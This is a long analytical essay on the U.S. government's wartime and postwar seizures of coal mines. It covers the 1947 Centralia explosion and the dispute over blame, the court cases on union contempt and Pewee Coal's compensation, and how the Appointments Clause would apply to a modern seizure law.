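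Robert Hartley and David Kenney's book *Death Underground* (2006) differs from Martin's account of the company's conduct. According to a review in Illinois Times, they found that mine officials did answer, saying in effect that the work would take too much time and money. The officials also argued that they had a patriotic duty to keep the mine producing at full capacity. Martin may have been describing different letters, but in both accounts the company failed to do the work.

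Martin recalled setting out "to overthrow the political machine of the governor of Illinois", so he had a motive to dwell on the state's failures. But he worked from the department's own records, and federal inspectors had independently found the same hazards as Scanlan.

In March 1946, four miners who were officials of Local 52 of the United Mine Workers wrote to Governor Green asking him "to please save our lives" by making the department enforce the law. They praised Scanlan and blamed his superiors. Green's investigating committee reported that the complaint "sounds a good deal worse than it really is", according to news reports that the United States Mine Rescue Association reproduces. Three of the four men who signed the letter later died in the explosion.

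By the time of the November inspection, the federal government had held the mine for more than five months and no longer had to rely on persuasion. Welly Hopkins, the union's lawyer, said that the inspectors had told the Interior Department about the blasting at the end of each shift and that Krug had done nothing to stop it. (He dated the inspection to November 3, which was a Sunday, so he may have been off by a day or two.)

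Lewis gave Congress more detail on April 3, in testimony excerpted in Past Daily's *John L. Lewis*. He said the inspectors had found excessive coal dust, no rock dust, and so little air at one point that their instrument did not register any. But the Bureau found rock dust on parts of the haulage roads after the explosion, according to its final report, quoted in US Deadly Events' *1947 — Mar 25, blasting causes dust explosion, Centralia No. 5 Coal Mine*. Either Lewis exaggerated or the company had spread some rock dust over the winter.

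*Inquiry Urged into Mine Disaster* (Chronicle (Levin), 1947) reports that the day after the explosion, Collisson, the Coal Mines Administrator, said his agency had not followed up because it had too few people to check promptly whether mines had corrected their violations. The agency usually gave mines a reasonable time and waited for the Bureau to inspect again. At Centralia, the Bureau returned about four and a half months later, a week before the explosion.

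At the pace Lewis reported, the Bureau would have needed more than six months to visit all of the roughly 3,000 mines the government held in late summer 1946, so a wait this long was not unusual. A manager who ignored an inspection could expect to hear nothing for months, and the next inspector could not order repairs either.

### The closures of April 1947

Lewis called a stoppage throughout the soft-coal industry from April 1 to April 6 to mourn the Centralia miners, saying the contract allowed memorial periods. About 400,000 men stopped work. Walter Thurmond, secretary of the southern operators' association, called it a strike and put the miners' lost wages at $28 million. Most factories had enough coal in stock to keep running.

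On April 3, the day Lewis testified, Krug closed 518 mines that the government believed were dangerous, about one in six of those it had held the previous summer. U.S. Steel, Jones & Laughlin and Republic Steel each had a mine on the list, according to *Miners Stay Out of Pits, Demand Safety Actions* (Coolidge, 1947), an article in the socialist newspaper Labor Action. The companies said they were surprised. A U.S. Steel official called the loss of 2,300 tons a day from its mine "negligible".

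Krug had acted nine days after the explosion. At its usual pace, the Bureau could have inspected only about 140 mines in that time, so he probably chose most of the 518 from reports the government already had. Coolidge asked why Krug had not closed them earlier if he already knew they were unsafe. If the reports were months old, Krug had no good reason to wait, because he had the same legal powers before the explosion.

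The mines closed for emergency inspections and could reopen only after federal inspectors passed them, according to a history published by Coal Age (2012). Lewis set a similar condition across the industry, telegraphing the union's district presidents to send men back as each mine was certified safe, according to *Many Miners Work in US*, a news report datelined April 8. Miners at many large northern pits returned almost as soon as the inspectors came out, while thousands in the South returned without waiting for an inspection. The United Press estimated that production was already at 75 percent of normal.

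The inspectors cannot have required full compliance with the code before certifying a mine. Only two mines had fully complied in all of 1946, and the companies could not have corrected dozens of violations at each mine within a few days. Presumably the inspectors checked for the worst hazards and left the rest for later.

A court also helped end the stoppage. Judge Goldsborough, who had fined the union over its November strike, said the union might still have to pay the full $3.5 million if Lewis did not show good faith. Lewis soon ordered the miners back, according to Time's *April Thaw*, and the government announced it would send undercover FBI agents into the coalfields to check on them. The miners had been losing wages and gradually returning to work even before the judge's decision.

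### How each side assigned blame

Lewis told a Senate committee on March 28 that the men were "murdered because of the criminal negligence of J. A. Krug", as quoted in US Deadly Events. He said Krug had never closed an unsafe mine or removed its manager. The encyclopedia entry *Centralia Mine Disaster* reports that Lewis wanted Krug dismissed, but that Truman refused and considered the mourning stoppage a sham.

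Krug's main defense is known partly through Lewis, his opponent. According to Lewis, Krug told the Senate committee that he had not moved to enforce the code because the inspector had not reported an imminent danger at Centralia. Lewis replied that danger was always imminent in a mine with that much dust and that little air. Lewis had the stronger argument, because the dust could have exploded on any day that the company blasted, and neither the inspector nor Krug could have known which day.

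Krug also defended his agency's overall record, saying that ten miners a month were alive who would have died at the death rate of the previous six years. An official of the Coal Mines Administration claimed a bigger improvement, from an average of 93 deaths a month before government operation to 72 during it. Krug may have counted Centralia while the official left it out, since the explosion adds about 11 deaths a month when averaged over ten months. Some of the improvement may have come from the November strike, when most miners were not underground. Krug still had to explain why his agency had not followed up a bad report on the Centralia mine, even if conditions were improving elsewhere.

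Krug's defenders argued that Lewis had known about the inspection too. Lewis said he knew about every unsafe mine in the country and pointed out that his November strike had closed them for 17 days. His defense was weak because the dispute with the government that autumn had mainly been about hours, vacation pay and the welfare fund. Goldsborough's order against the strike also kept the Krug-Lewis agreement in force, including the safety committees' right to take men out of danger.

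The New York Post blamed both Green and the union's leaders for failing to act on the local's complaint. Johnston (1947) quoted its editorial, which suggested that the dead miners might have wanted prompt action from "the top men in their union" when their warnings got no result.

A company official said the company had been working on the inspectors' recommendations but could not finish everything within a few days. That explanation was reasonable for the inspections a week before the explosion, but not for the November inspection or Scanlan's years of reports.

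The company's assistant superintendent, H. C. Niermann, also testified that he had noticed a strong smell of powder in the mine. According to Coolidge, the company would have escaped responsibility if a large store of powder had gone off by accident. But the mine manager, the hoist operator and the night foreman had noticed no powder smoke, and the coroner found no powder burns on the bodies. The Bureau's investigators concluded that the company's blasting had ignited coal dust, causing the explosion.

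In Illinois, Green went to the mine on April 1 and announced that Medill had resigned "for the good of the service", according to the Evening Star's *U.S. Mines Director Resigns* (1947). Scanlan had accused Medill of forbidding state inspectors to use their power to close unsafe mines. An Illinois government report later blamed the dust on a "weak, ineffectual, and indifferent policy" on enforcing the state's mining laws, as quoted in doc.surf's *1947 Centralia mine disaster*.

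Senator Brooks of Illinois, a Republican like Green, instead demanded an inquiry into whether a federal officer's negligence had contributed to the explosion. A special Senate subcommittee held six days of hearings between April 3 and April 17 (U.S. Congress, *Investigation of mine explosion at Centralia, Ill*, 1947). Senator Cordon submitted a report on the disaster to the Senate on June 5.

### Whether divided authority caused the failure

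The division of authority helps explain why the government did not act on the November inspection, but not why the mine was still so dangerous by then.

Krug and Collisson provide the best evidence against the arrangement. Inspectors described the hazards, but Krug waited for them to call the danger imminent. Collisson's staff could act against a manager but relied on the Bureau to find out whether he had made repairs. Each agency could do its usual job without anyone removing the coal dust.

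Krug could have fixed this himself, however, because he was in charge of both agencies. He could have told inspectors to mark the mines where an explosion was most likely, or set a deadline for repairs at those mines. His mine closures in April show how quickly he could act without any new law. The shortage of staff was a separate problem, since a single agency with the same number of people would also have struggled to check 100,000 violations.

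Illinois is a useful comparison because one state department both inspected mines and enforced the law. Its inspector found the dust hazard and had legal authority to close an unsafe mine, but he said his director had forbidden him to use it. The department failed for years before the federal seizure, so putting inspection and enforcement in one agency was not enough. After the company's own conduct, weak state enforcement best explains why the dust was still there in 1946. But it does not excuse the federal government, which could have used its own power over the mine's manager without state approval.

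Congress went back to relying on the states in August 1947, after the mines had returned to their owners. It created federal safety standards for soft-coal mines, but inspectors could only notify the operator and the state agency of violations. They could not enforce the standards, which expired after a year, according to MSHA's *1947* (2015). The coal companies had opposed stronger measures. In June, their association's lawyer, Charles Farrington, told a Senate subcommittee that safety was "a matter of constant education", in testimony quoted by the Cry Wolf Project.

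On December 21, 1951, another mine explosion killed 119 men at West Frankfort, Illinois. Truman (1952) cited both disasters when he asked Congress to act, and in July 1952 Congress passed a law to prevent major mine disasters. The West Frankfort mine was under private control, so a disaster on this scale evidently did not require government possession. The explosion is weaker evidence about divided authority, because federal inspectors there still depended on others to enforce safety rules.

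Pressure for output clearly influenced the company, if Hartley and Kenney are right about its replies. It may also have influenced federal officials, whose main task was to keep coal coming and who had just been through Lewis's strike. By April, when Krug closed the 518 mines, the miners were already out and factories had coal in stock, so closing mines disrupted supply much less than it would have in December. But nobody has produced an order or letter showing that officials spared Centralia to protect production. They could also have kept the mine open and made the company blast after the day shift left, which would have delayed the night shift somewhat but lost little coal.

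The local safety committee had the only federal power that someone at the mine could use without waiting for Washington. None of the main accounts describes the Centralia committee using it, although local union officials had feared an explosion for at least a year. The wording of the agreement may have discouraged the committee. It suited a loose roof or a pocket of gas, where a committee could move men out of one area for a few hours. At Centralia, dust had covered most of the mine for years, so the committee would have had to stop nearly all work, perhaps for weeks, and the men would have lost their wages. A young miner from a neighboring town asked Martin where else he could earn $13.05 a day, when the railroads paid eight or nine.

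The committee would also have been acting soon after a court heavily fined the union for a strike, and an order to empty the mine could have looked like another strike. Even so, miners across the country refused to enter unsafe mines that April, and most faced no punishment. The men at Centralia could probably have done the same that winter if Lewis had backed them. He knew what the inspectors had found and, unlike a local committee, could have pressed Krug directly.

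## How courts assigned control and losses

At Centralia, Krug had legal authority over a mine that the company's own managers ran. From 1947 to 1958, federal courts ruled on the legal consequences of this arrangement. To defend against a $3.5 million fine for its November 1946 strike, the United Mine Workers argued that the companies still controlled the mines. The Pewee Coal Company, which wanted the government to cover its losses, argued that the government had controlled them.

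### Whether the miners worked for the government

The Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932 barred federal courts from issuing injunctions in most labor disputes. Judges had often used injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it, to break strikes. The government itself had sought them during the railroad strikes of 1894 and 1922. In November 1946, Judge Goldsborough had no power to order Lewis to withdraw his notice ending the Krug-Lewis agreement if the miners still worked for private companies, but the government could argue that the act did not cover them if they worked for the United States.

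Vinson accepted the government's argument, holding first that Congress had not meant the act to cover the government's disputes with its own employees. Under an old rule, a law that takes away existing rights does not bind the government unless Congress makes that clear in the text. Representative LaGuardia, the bill's sponsor in the House, had also told members that he did not see how it could apply to the United States. Vinson then held that the miners counted as federal employees for the purposes of the case. Krug had bargained with their union about pay, safety and welfare, as an employer would, and the operators were not parties to the contract. Lewis had taken the same view in November 1946, when he called the operators "strangers" to the agreement and wrote of the "400,000 men who now serve the Government of the United States".

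Vinson answered the union's argument about the private managers by pointing out that the Administrator could remove them, which left the government in "ultimate control". The union also cited the financial rules, under which the companies kept the earnings, bore the losses, paid the taxes and could still be sued. Vinson thought these rules had little bearing on the government's relationship with the miners, and he expressly left open whether they were valid.

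Vinson relied on a power written into the Regulations and did not ask how often officials used it. His argument was strongest on labor terms, which Krug had set himself, but weaker as a description of the mines as a whole, because company presidents decided almost everything else.

Vinson gave a second reason for upholding the convictions. When a judge's power to issue an order is seriously in doubt, people must obey the order until a court sets it aside, and a court can punish them for disobeying even if the judge turns out to have lacked that power. The union could therefore have lost on criminal contempt even if the miners were private employees. But the Court thought the fine too large and required the union to pay $700,000 outright, and the other $2.8 million only if it failed to withdraw Lewis's notice within five days of the Court's formal order.

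Four of the nine justices thought the Norris-LaGuardia Act forbade the injunction. One of them, Frankfurter, still voted to uphold the criminal contempt convictions, for Vinson's second reason. He described the miners' relation to the government as a hybrid, because they were neither ordinary employees of a private company nor like Treasury clerks, who had never bargained collectively over their pay. He thought the government resembled a receiver, the person a court appoints to keep a troubled company going, and he saw no sign that Congress wanted to allow injunctions against the workers of a company in receivership.

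Frankfurter's best evidence was the history of the War Labor Disputes Act. In 1943 its sponsor, Senator Connally, proposed letting courts issue injunctions to protect seized plants, and the Senate rejected the proposal. Frankfurter wrote that if the government had this power anyway, "voting down the amendment had the same effect as voting it up". Vinson replied that the House had never rejected injunctions in seized plants, and that senators speaking in 1943 could not change the meaning of an act passed in 1932.

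The government's conduct supports Frankfurter. In May 1946 the administration asked Congress for a law that would have allowed such injunctions, but the bill never passed. Justice Rutledge, who dissented, counted 36 War Labor Board cases between June 1943 and August 1945 that ended in a seizure, and the government did not obtain a labor injunction in any of them. Officials may not have needed an injunction during the war, but they apparently did not assume that seizing a plant entitled them to one.

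Justice Murphy, the other dissenter, called government possession a "temporary gloss" on a private dispute. He noted that Krug had also treated the dispute as private when he told Lewis to take the union's demands to the owners. Murphy warned that a future government could break any strike by seizing the business at the employer's request, getting an injunction against the workers as its own employees, and handing the business back once they returned to work. He thought this was essentially what had happened in the coal mines. His description is unfair to the seizure as a whole, since the operators spent a year protesting the contract Krug had signed. It better fits November and December 1946, when the government fought the union's new demands and the operators only had to wait.

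Justices Black and Douglas supplied two of the five votes for the government's argument about the act, which would have failed without them. They agreed that the miners were federal employees because they believed the government was running the mines for its own account "as a matter of law", with the profits and losses belonging to it, whatever the Regulations implied. Otherwise, they wrote, the government would in effect be asking for an injunction on behalf of private employers, which the act prohibited.

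### Who bore the risk under the Regulations

Under section 801.17 of the Regulations, which Ickes wrote, a mine ran for the government's account only if the Administrator had said so in writing. The United States Court of Claims printed three other sections, which gave companies a series of choices about who would be financially responsible.

| Section | When it applied | What the company did | What followed |
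|---|---|---|---|
| 801.25 | During possession | Signed an agreement confirming that it alone was financially responsible | It escaped the limits in 801.26, and could reserve claims for damage from a specific federal order |
| 801.26 | During possession | Did not sign | It needed clearance for dividends, major unusual payments and unusual debts |
| 801.40, first option | Within ten days of the mine's return | Approved everything the operating manager had done | It gave up all claims against the government |
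| 801.40, second option | Within ten days of the mine's return | Did the same, with one exception | It kept the right to claim for damage directly caused by a specific federal order |
| 801.40, no option chosen | After those ten days | Signed nothing | It had to give the government full accounts |

A company could cancel the 801.25 agreement on ten days' notice. If a company had no such agreement, its operating manager had to notify the Administrator at least ten days before making an unusual payment. The manager had to explain why the payment was necessary and whether the company would have enough working capital left to keep producing coal, and could pay only after the Administrator said he had no objection. The rule protected production by preventing owners from draining a mine's cash while the government held the mine.

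The last row of the table shows the most serious consequence for companies. If a company signed nothing, the Administrator could assume that it meant to claim that the mine had run for the government's account. In that case, the company and its operating manager had to account to the government for the proceeds. They had to provide balance sheets for the start and end of possession, a profit and loss statement, an inventory, a record of costs and tonnage, and explanations of bad debts, depreciation and dealings with affiliated companies.

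This gave profitable companies a good reason to sign and accept responsibility, because the government could ask for the profits if it had really been running the business. Companies that had lost money had no profits to hand over. Companies also made this choice after possession ended, when they knew whether they had made or lost money. Ickes had therefore given the unprofitable ones a reason to refuse responsibility.

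Pewee refused to comply with section 801.40 after each of its last three seizures. A government agent wrote to remind it of the rule in August 1945, but the company assumed the executive branch would not compensate it and still did not comply. Its refusal does not appear to have hurt its case in court.

### Pewee's first case

Pewee lost $36,128.96 during the first seizure, from May 1 to October 12, 1943, and sued for the whole amount. The government answered that it had never taken the mine. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation for a "taking" of private property, even a temporary one.

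Whitaker rejected the government's defense and found a taking, reasoning that the seizure had been real enough to bring the miners back. Ickes had used the oath and the flag to convince the miners that they would be working for the government, and Whitaker was "loath to say that the Government practiced a fraud upon them".

Pewee still had to prove what the taking had cost it. Courts usually award fair rent for the temporary use of property, but Pewee had asked for its operating losses. Whitaker found no proof that the government had caused those losses, and thought the fault in the coal seam and the company's poor mining were more likely causes.

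He relied on a Supreme Court decision about the Marion and Rye Valley Railway. The President had included the railway in the wartime takeover of the railroads in December 1917, but the company continued to run its trains as before and kept its earnings. The Court awarded the company nothing because the government had taken nothing of value from it and caused it no loss.

Pewee's case was different because Ickes ordered operating managers to carry out a War Labor Board decision that increased what miners were owed. The wage agreement in force before the strike gave miners $20 in vacation pay. On May 25, 1943, the Board approved $50, along with refunds of charges such as the rent miners paid for their lamps. Whitaker understood that the Board's decision did not bind Pewee, but obeying Ickes's order cost the company $2,241.26. Whitaker awarded that amount, about 6 percent of the company's loss.

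### How the Supreme Court split in 1951

Only the government took the case to the Supreme Court, so the justices could cancel Pewee's award or leave it unchanged, but they could not increase it. All nine agreed that the government had taken the mine, but they divided three ways over payment.

| Justices | What the government owed for a seizure like this one | Vote on the $2,241.26 |
|---|---|---|
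| Black, Frankfurter, Douglas, Jackson | All operating losses, unless the company had agreed to bear them | Uphold |
| Reed | Only losses that the government's own acts had caused | Uphold |
| Burton, Vinson, Clark, Minton | Nothing, since the company had proved neither a rental value nor a loss caused by the government | Cancel |

Black reasoned that anyone who runs a business, including the United States, is entitled to its profits and must bear its losses. The government had become the proprietor by choosing to step in, and he thought it irrelevant that Pewee might have lost even more without the seizure. His reasoning was close to what he and Douglas had written in 1947.

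Black allowed an exception where a company had expressly or implicitly agreed to bear its own losses. He did not decide whether Pewee had agreed to bear the rest of its $36,128.96 loss, because the company had not appealed. The United States Court of Claims later wrote that four justices thought Pewee was entitled to the full sum, but Black had stated only a general principle.

The justices divided differently than they had in the case against the union. Frankfurter and Jackson, who had not thought that possession entitled the government to an injunction, now agreed with Black that it made the government responsible for losses. Vinson had written that the government kept ultimate control of the mines, and Clark had been the Attorney General who brought the case against the union. Both now thought the government owed Pewee nothing. Their position was consistent, since an owner can lose control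 of a business without losing money, but it would have let the government use its control to get an injunction without paying Pewee for its losses.

Reed's vote decided the case. In his opinion, he warned that making the government pay every operating loss would have "disastrous consequences" when it had to take over businesses with a long record of losing money, such as certain railroads and coal mines. Section 801.40 increased this danger because it let profitable companies keep their profits by signing an agreement. Under Black's rule, the government might therefore have paid the losses of unprofitable mines without receiving anything from profitable ones.

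Reed distinguished a seizure like Pewee's from one in which the government puts the owners out and uses their property for something new. If the government only supervised a losing business during an emergency, he thought it should pay for losses that its own acts had caused, for example by increasing the business's losses or by keeping it running when it would otherwise have closed. The order on vacation pay increased Pewee's losses, because Pewee had no legal or business need to make those payments.

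Burton and the other dissenters did not think even this order had caused a loss. Their view has some merit, since the miners were striking for better terms and a private settlement might have cost Pewee just as much.

### The later seizures

In 1958, the United States Court of Claims decided Pewee's suits over its other three seizures. It held that these were takings too and looked for the point on which the five justices in the 1951 majority had agreed. It concluded that Pewee could recover the amount by which federal orders had increased its losses, and called this "the law which controls this case".

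| Period of possession | Coal produced | Net loss | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1 to October 12, 1943 | No figure in the judgments | $36,128.96 | $2,241.26 |
| November 1, 1943, to June 21, 1944 | About 42,000 tons | $4,365.14 | $1,080.00 |
| April 10 to June 13, 1945 | 7,298 tons | $3,077.14 | None |
| May 22, 1946, to June 30, 1947 | 30,265 tons | $64,298.02 | $3,065.48 |

The last three losses came to $71,740.30 and the awards to $4,145.48, plus interest at 4 percent a year. Over all four seizures, Pewee recovered about 6 cents for each dollar it lost. In 1945 the government took the mine for nine weeks but gave no order that raised the company's costs, so it owed nothing for that seizure.

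The court had first found that Pewee could not have rented out the mine. Nobody would have wanted a short lease on a mine with a strike and much worn-out equipment. Pewee was itself a tenant, and both of its landlords would have had to approve a sublease. Some people had been willing to pay 35 cents a ton for a long lease, while Pewee paid its landlords 10 cents. Keeping the difference on the coal it mined during these three seizures would have earned Pewee almost $20,000. But Pewee did not show that the landlords would have agreed, or how much of the extra money they would have demanded.

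Reed's second example, which the court did not discuss, might have helped the company more. The court found no evidence that Pewee could have operated during the strikes without the seizures, so Pewee's lawyers could have argued that the whole loss came from a business that ran only because of the government. But the court also found no evidence that the company would have lost less without the seizures. Closing the mine would not have stopped its expenses, since Pewee owed its landlords royalties on at least 100,000 tons a year, or $10,000, even if it produced no coal.

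The court also did not explain why it counted some costs and ignored others. In 1946 the government ordered Pewee to follow every term of the Krug-Lewis agreement, including a raise of $1.85 a day. The court counted only vacation pay and the welfare and retirement benefits, and found that no other federal requirement had increased the company's costs. Perhaps it thought that higher coal prices had covered the raise, or that Pewee would have had to grant one anyway, but either reason could also have applied to the vacation pay.

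Most of the first award probably went to Frank Garland, Pewee's wartime president. In November 1944 he and his associates gave up $50,761.11 in claims against Pewee for back pay, expenses and commissions, in return for whatever the company won in its suit over the first seizure, which turned out to be $2,241.26. Garland later sold his shares, but he hired the lawyers for the other two suits and filed the first of them without the company's permission. The government asked the court to dismiss both, arguing that Pewee had no real interest in them. The court refused because federal law barred the transfer of claims against the United States in this way, so the claims still belonged to Pewee.

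### The price of giving orders

By 1958, formal government control of a mine counted as a taking, even if officials did not interfere with its managers. But if the owner could not prove a rental value, the government paid only the costs that its own orders had added.

The rule gives officials a financial reason to issue few orders, although neglect may do more damage than intervening. If a regional manager had told Pewee to leave stronger pillars of coal, the company could have claimed the cost. If he had said nothing and the roof had fallen in, the company would have borne the loss.

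The Supreme Court ruled four years after the last mines went back to their owners, so its decision cannot explain how Ickes and Krug behaved. But their staffs already knew that orders could be expensive, because by the second seizure at the latest, the Regulations let companies reserve claims for damage from specific federal orders. A court judgment was still a remote threat. The Coal Mines Administration had closed by the time Whitaker made the first award in 1950, so the award could not have come out of its budget.

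Pewee's award for the last seizure came to about 10 cents for each ton it mined. At that rate, claims from an industry producing 12 million tons a week could have reached about $1.2 million weekly. Krug ordered the payments anyway, because he could not have ended the strike without them. The potential cost was more likely to affect decisions about orders that no one was striking to get, such as an instruction to repair a roof.

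Fear of owing compensation should also have been weak where the law already required a company to act. At Centralia, both Illinois law and the federal code required the company to control its coal dust. Under Reed's test, a company could claim only extra losses, and the cost of obeying a state law that applied regardless of the seizure was not extra. Krug could have ordered the company to spread rock dust with little risk of having to pay for it, so fear of compensation is a poor excuse for the government's failure there.

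The other justices' rules would have created different incentives. Under Black's rule, the government would also have paid for losses caused by neglect, so officials would have had good reason to send an engineer to Pewee. But company presidents would have been spending the government's money, and some would have spent it carelessly. Under Burton's rule, officials could have given orders like the one on vacation pay without worrying about the cost, and the owners would have paid for a public policy they had not chosen.

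The government took on the most financial risk when it replaced a mine's manager. Ralph Fox's mine earned a profit of 78 cents a ton in December 1946, the month before naval officers removed him. Under federal management it lost $824.17 between January 7 and 31 and another $2,975.32 in the first half of February, according to Baker. The mine produced more coal in January than in an average month under Fox, but administrative costs rose from $680 a month to at least $2,850. These figures exclude the pay of four Navy men at the mine; officials had not yet decided whether to charge the mine for it. In February the new managers also miscalculated and broke into an abandoned surface mine, and Baker expected spring rain to pour in through the hole. Under Reed's test, it would have been hard for the government to blame losses like these on Fox.

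The Old King Coal Company sued in Iowa over the government's refusal to return its mine. Early in the 1946–47 coal season, the company's president had told Krug that nobody would buy its coal at the price needed to cover the Krug-Lewis terms, and had asked for the mine back. The Coal Mines Administrator let the mine stand idle but kept possession until June 30, 1947. The company argued that it could have operated the mine itself and avoided an irreparable loss.

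The Old King Coal Company sued under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people recover damages for wrongful acts by federal employees but excludes decisions that the law leaves to an official's judgment. In *Old King Coal Co. v. United States*, Switzer (1949) dismissed the case under that exclusion. He reasoned that the seizure would have failed at the outset if every owner could have demanded his mine back. The company's lawyer admitted that he knew of no similar case.

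A claim for just compensation might have had a better chance. The company could have argued that two federal decisions caused its loss, the order to follow the Krug-Lewis agreement and the refusal to return the mine. But it would have had to prove that the mine could have made money under private operation that winter, when the union would not let its members work without a contract.

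## Whether Congress could use the same arrangement today

The War Labor Disputes Act expired when the last coal seizure ended in June 1947, and Congress has not replaced it. In April 1952, a few hours before a national steel strike was due to begin, Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills without such a law. Sawyer called on the companies' presidents to serve as operating managers for the United States, as Ickes and Krug had done in coal.

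The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman. No statute authorized the seizure. The Court noted that Congress had provided other ways to deal with such strikes and had refused to allow seizures to settle labor disputes. Clark, who had been Attorney General during the last coal seizure, voted against Truman. But Black, who wrote the Court's opinion, accepted that Congress could have authorized the President to take the mills. He did not object to using company presidents as managers, so the case did not test that part of the arrangement.

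A President still has one narrower power, under the Selective Service Act of 1948, to take over a plant whose owner refuses to fill certain government orders. Section 9 of the 1940 act gave a similar power before Congress amended it. To seize a plant whose owner had not refused such an order, the government would need a new statute. That statute would have to meet constitutional rules that have become stricter since the 1940s, especially those on who may exercise federal power.

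### Which posts are federal offices

Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the President appoints officers of the United States with the Senate's consent. Congress may instead let the President alone, a court or the head of a department appoint "inferior officers". The clause does not cover ordinary employees. If an official should have been appointed as an officer but was not, a company could ask a court to throw out that official's order.

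The modern test for who is an officer comes from three Supreme Court decisions. In *United States v. Germaine* (1879), the Court held that surgeons the government hired for periodic medical examinations were not officers, because their duties were only occasional. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), it added that an officer exercises "significant authority pursuant to the laws of the United States". In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), it applied both requirements to the Securities and Exchange Commission's administrative law judges and concluded that they were officers, partly because they had career appointments to posts whose duties and pay Congress had set by statute.

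The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel restated the test in *The Test for Determining “Officer” Status Under the Appointments Clause* (2025). A person needs a constitutional appointment if he holds a continuing position in the federal government and exercises significant authority.

A temporary post can still be "continuing". The Office of Legal Counsel considers whether the duties would pass to a successor, how long the post is likely to last, and whether its work is more than incidental to the government's operations. The independent counsel in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) was an officer despite serving for a limited time. In an 1890 case, however, a merchant whom the government picked to help settle a single customs dispute was not an officer.

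Applied to the coal program, the test probably gives these results:

| Post | Continuing position? | Significant authority? | Probable status today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal Mines Administrator | Yes; at least three men held it in turn | Yes; all the Secretary's powers over the mines | Inferior officer |
| Deputy Administrator | Yes | Yes; the same powers, under supervision | Inferior officer |
| Regional manager | Probably | Probably; he could give companies orders on output, sales and finance | Inferior officer |
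| Operating manager with the powers he had in 1943 | Uncertain | Little | Private agent |
| Operating manager who could also bind the government or outsiders | Uncertain | Yes | Inferior officer, if the post is continuing |

The regional managers seem to have rarely used their powers, but that would not have made them employees rather than officers. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) quotes a Supreme Court ruling that an officer does not lose that status by sometimes doing an employee's work.

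### Whether an operating manager would be an officer

An operating manager was arguably an officer. The Secretary designated him to run a mine for the United States, and if he declined, someone else took over the same duties. Some managers held the post for thirteen months during the last seizure. Managers also directed miners whom Vinson counted as federal employees.

Ickes wrote in a regulation that operating managers were not officers or employees of the United States, but neither a regulation nor a statute can settle the constitutional question. Congress had declared by statute that Amtrak, the passenger railroad, was not a government agency, but in *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (1995), the Supreme Court treated it as part of the government when a citizen claimed that it had violated his right to free speech. The Court reasoned that the government had created Amtrak for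 its own purposes and kept permanent authority to appoint most of its directors.

The Office of Legal Counsel uses the same approach for the Appointments Clause. Under that approach, a seized coal company would probably not be part of the government, because the government did not create the company and held its mines only temporarily. This reasoning applies less well to the operating manager, because the government did create his post.

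His lack of a federal salary would not settle the matter either. The Office of Legal Counsel regards pay as relevant but not essential, and the Supreme Court has recently dealt with officers who were unpaid volunteers.

The better argument against officer status is that an operating manager had little federal authority. He needed a specific order to commit the government to anything, and did nearly everything else as the company's agent.

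The size of a manager's mine would not determine whether he was an officer. Baker and colleagues discuss Mary Comans, the chief financial officer of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, who supervised about 450 people and administered a budget of roughly $45 billion. A federal judge still doubted that she was an officer. Baker and colleagues thought she probably was, but only because regulations let her approve certain disaster costs. By their reasoning, a manager could run an enormous company and remain a private agent. He would become an officer, even at a small company, if a regulation let him make a decision with legal force. Krug withheld one such power from his managers by barring them from fining miners without the Administrator's authorization.

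The operating managers of 1943 therefore probably did not need appointment under the Constitution's Appointments Clause. But this argument depends on their having had little authority to act for the government, and it would be weaker if a new statute gave managers more discretion.

### Creating the posts above him

The Administrator had substantial authority, but no statute mentioned his post. Ickes created it by departmental order, and the Appointments Clause refers to offices "established by Law".

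The law review article *Offices and Administrative Delegations* (2024) offers a possible defense of the arrangement. It argues that only Congress can create an office, but an officer may delegate even broad duties to agents who act in his name. On this view, Moreell exercised Krug's authority and did not need to be appointed as an officer.

By the same argument, the delegation lapses when the office becomes vacant, because an agent cannot act in the name of an officer who has left. Ickes resigned in February 1946, when the government held no coal mines, so the problem never arose. If Krug had resigned during the last seizure, every order from the Coal Mines Administration would have been open to challenge until he had a successor.

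Congress could avoid this dispute by creating the senior posts in the statute and authorizing the Secretary to fill them. The statute would need to state explicitly who makes the appointments. Under Ickes's Regulations, the Administrator chose the operating managers, including any outsiders. If managers had enough power to be officers, letting him choose them would no longer be legally safe, because he did not head a department. Staff could still suggest names. The Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* distinguishes between delegating the power to appoint and giving this kind of help, which is probably lawful if the appointing official makes the final decision.

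### How much supervision the Constitution requires

An inferior officer must have a superior, but the superior need not supervise the officer closely. The leading recent case is the Supreme Court's *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (2025), which concerned the 16 volunteer medical experts on the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force. Before 2010 they only gave advice and were not officers. The Affordable Care Act then required most health insurers to cover the services they rated highly, and both sides agreed that this had made them officers.

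Braidwood, a company that objected to the coverage rules, argued that the members were principal officers, whom only the President could appoint, with the Senate's consent. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for six justices, held that they were inferior officers because the Secretary of Health and Human Services could remove them at will and block a recommendation before it took effect. The Secretary did not have to review every decision, as long as he had the discretion to.

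The coal program would pass this test easily. The Secretary could overrule or dismiss anyone below him, and it would not matter legally that each regional manager was responsible for hundreds of mines. Krug had all the formal control that Kavanaugh required, yet officials under him let the November 1946 report on Centralia wait for another inspection. So whether a program complies with the Appointments Clause is a poor measure of whether anyone is supervising a seized business.

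In *Braidwood*, the Court relied on both the Secretary's power to remove officers and the power to review their decisions. An essay in the Harvard Law Review, *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc*, points out that the Court did not explain how the two interact. Because of this uncertainty, a new seizure law should give the Secretary both powers over the Administrator.

The case also shows the risk of vague drafting, since one clear sentence in the original statute would have avoided most of the argument. Congress had written only that an agency director would "convene" the Task Force. Kavanaugh had to read "convene" as including a power to appoint, and combine it with a 1966 reorganization plan, to find that the Secretary could appoint the members. The Secretary had reappointed them himself while the case was on appeal.

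### Protecting the Administrator from the President

Congress might want an Administrator who could resist political pressure and, for example, close a dangerous mine during a coal shortage. The obvious method is to let the President remove him only for misconduct or neglect. Congress used this method for many agencies in the twentieth century, but in June 2026 the Supreme Court largely ended it for agency heads.

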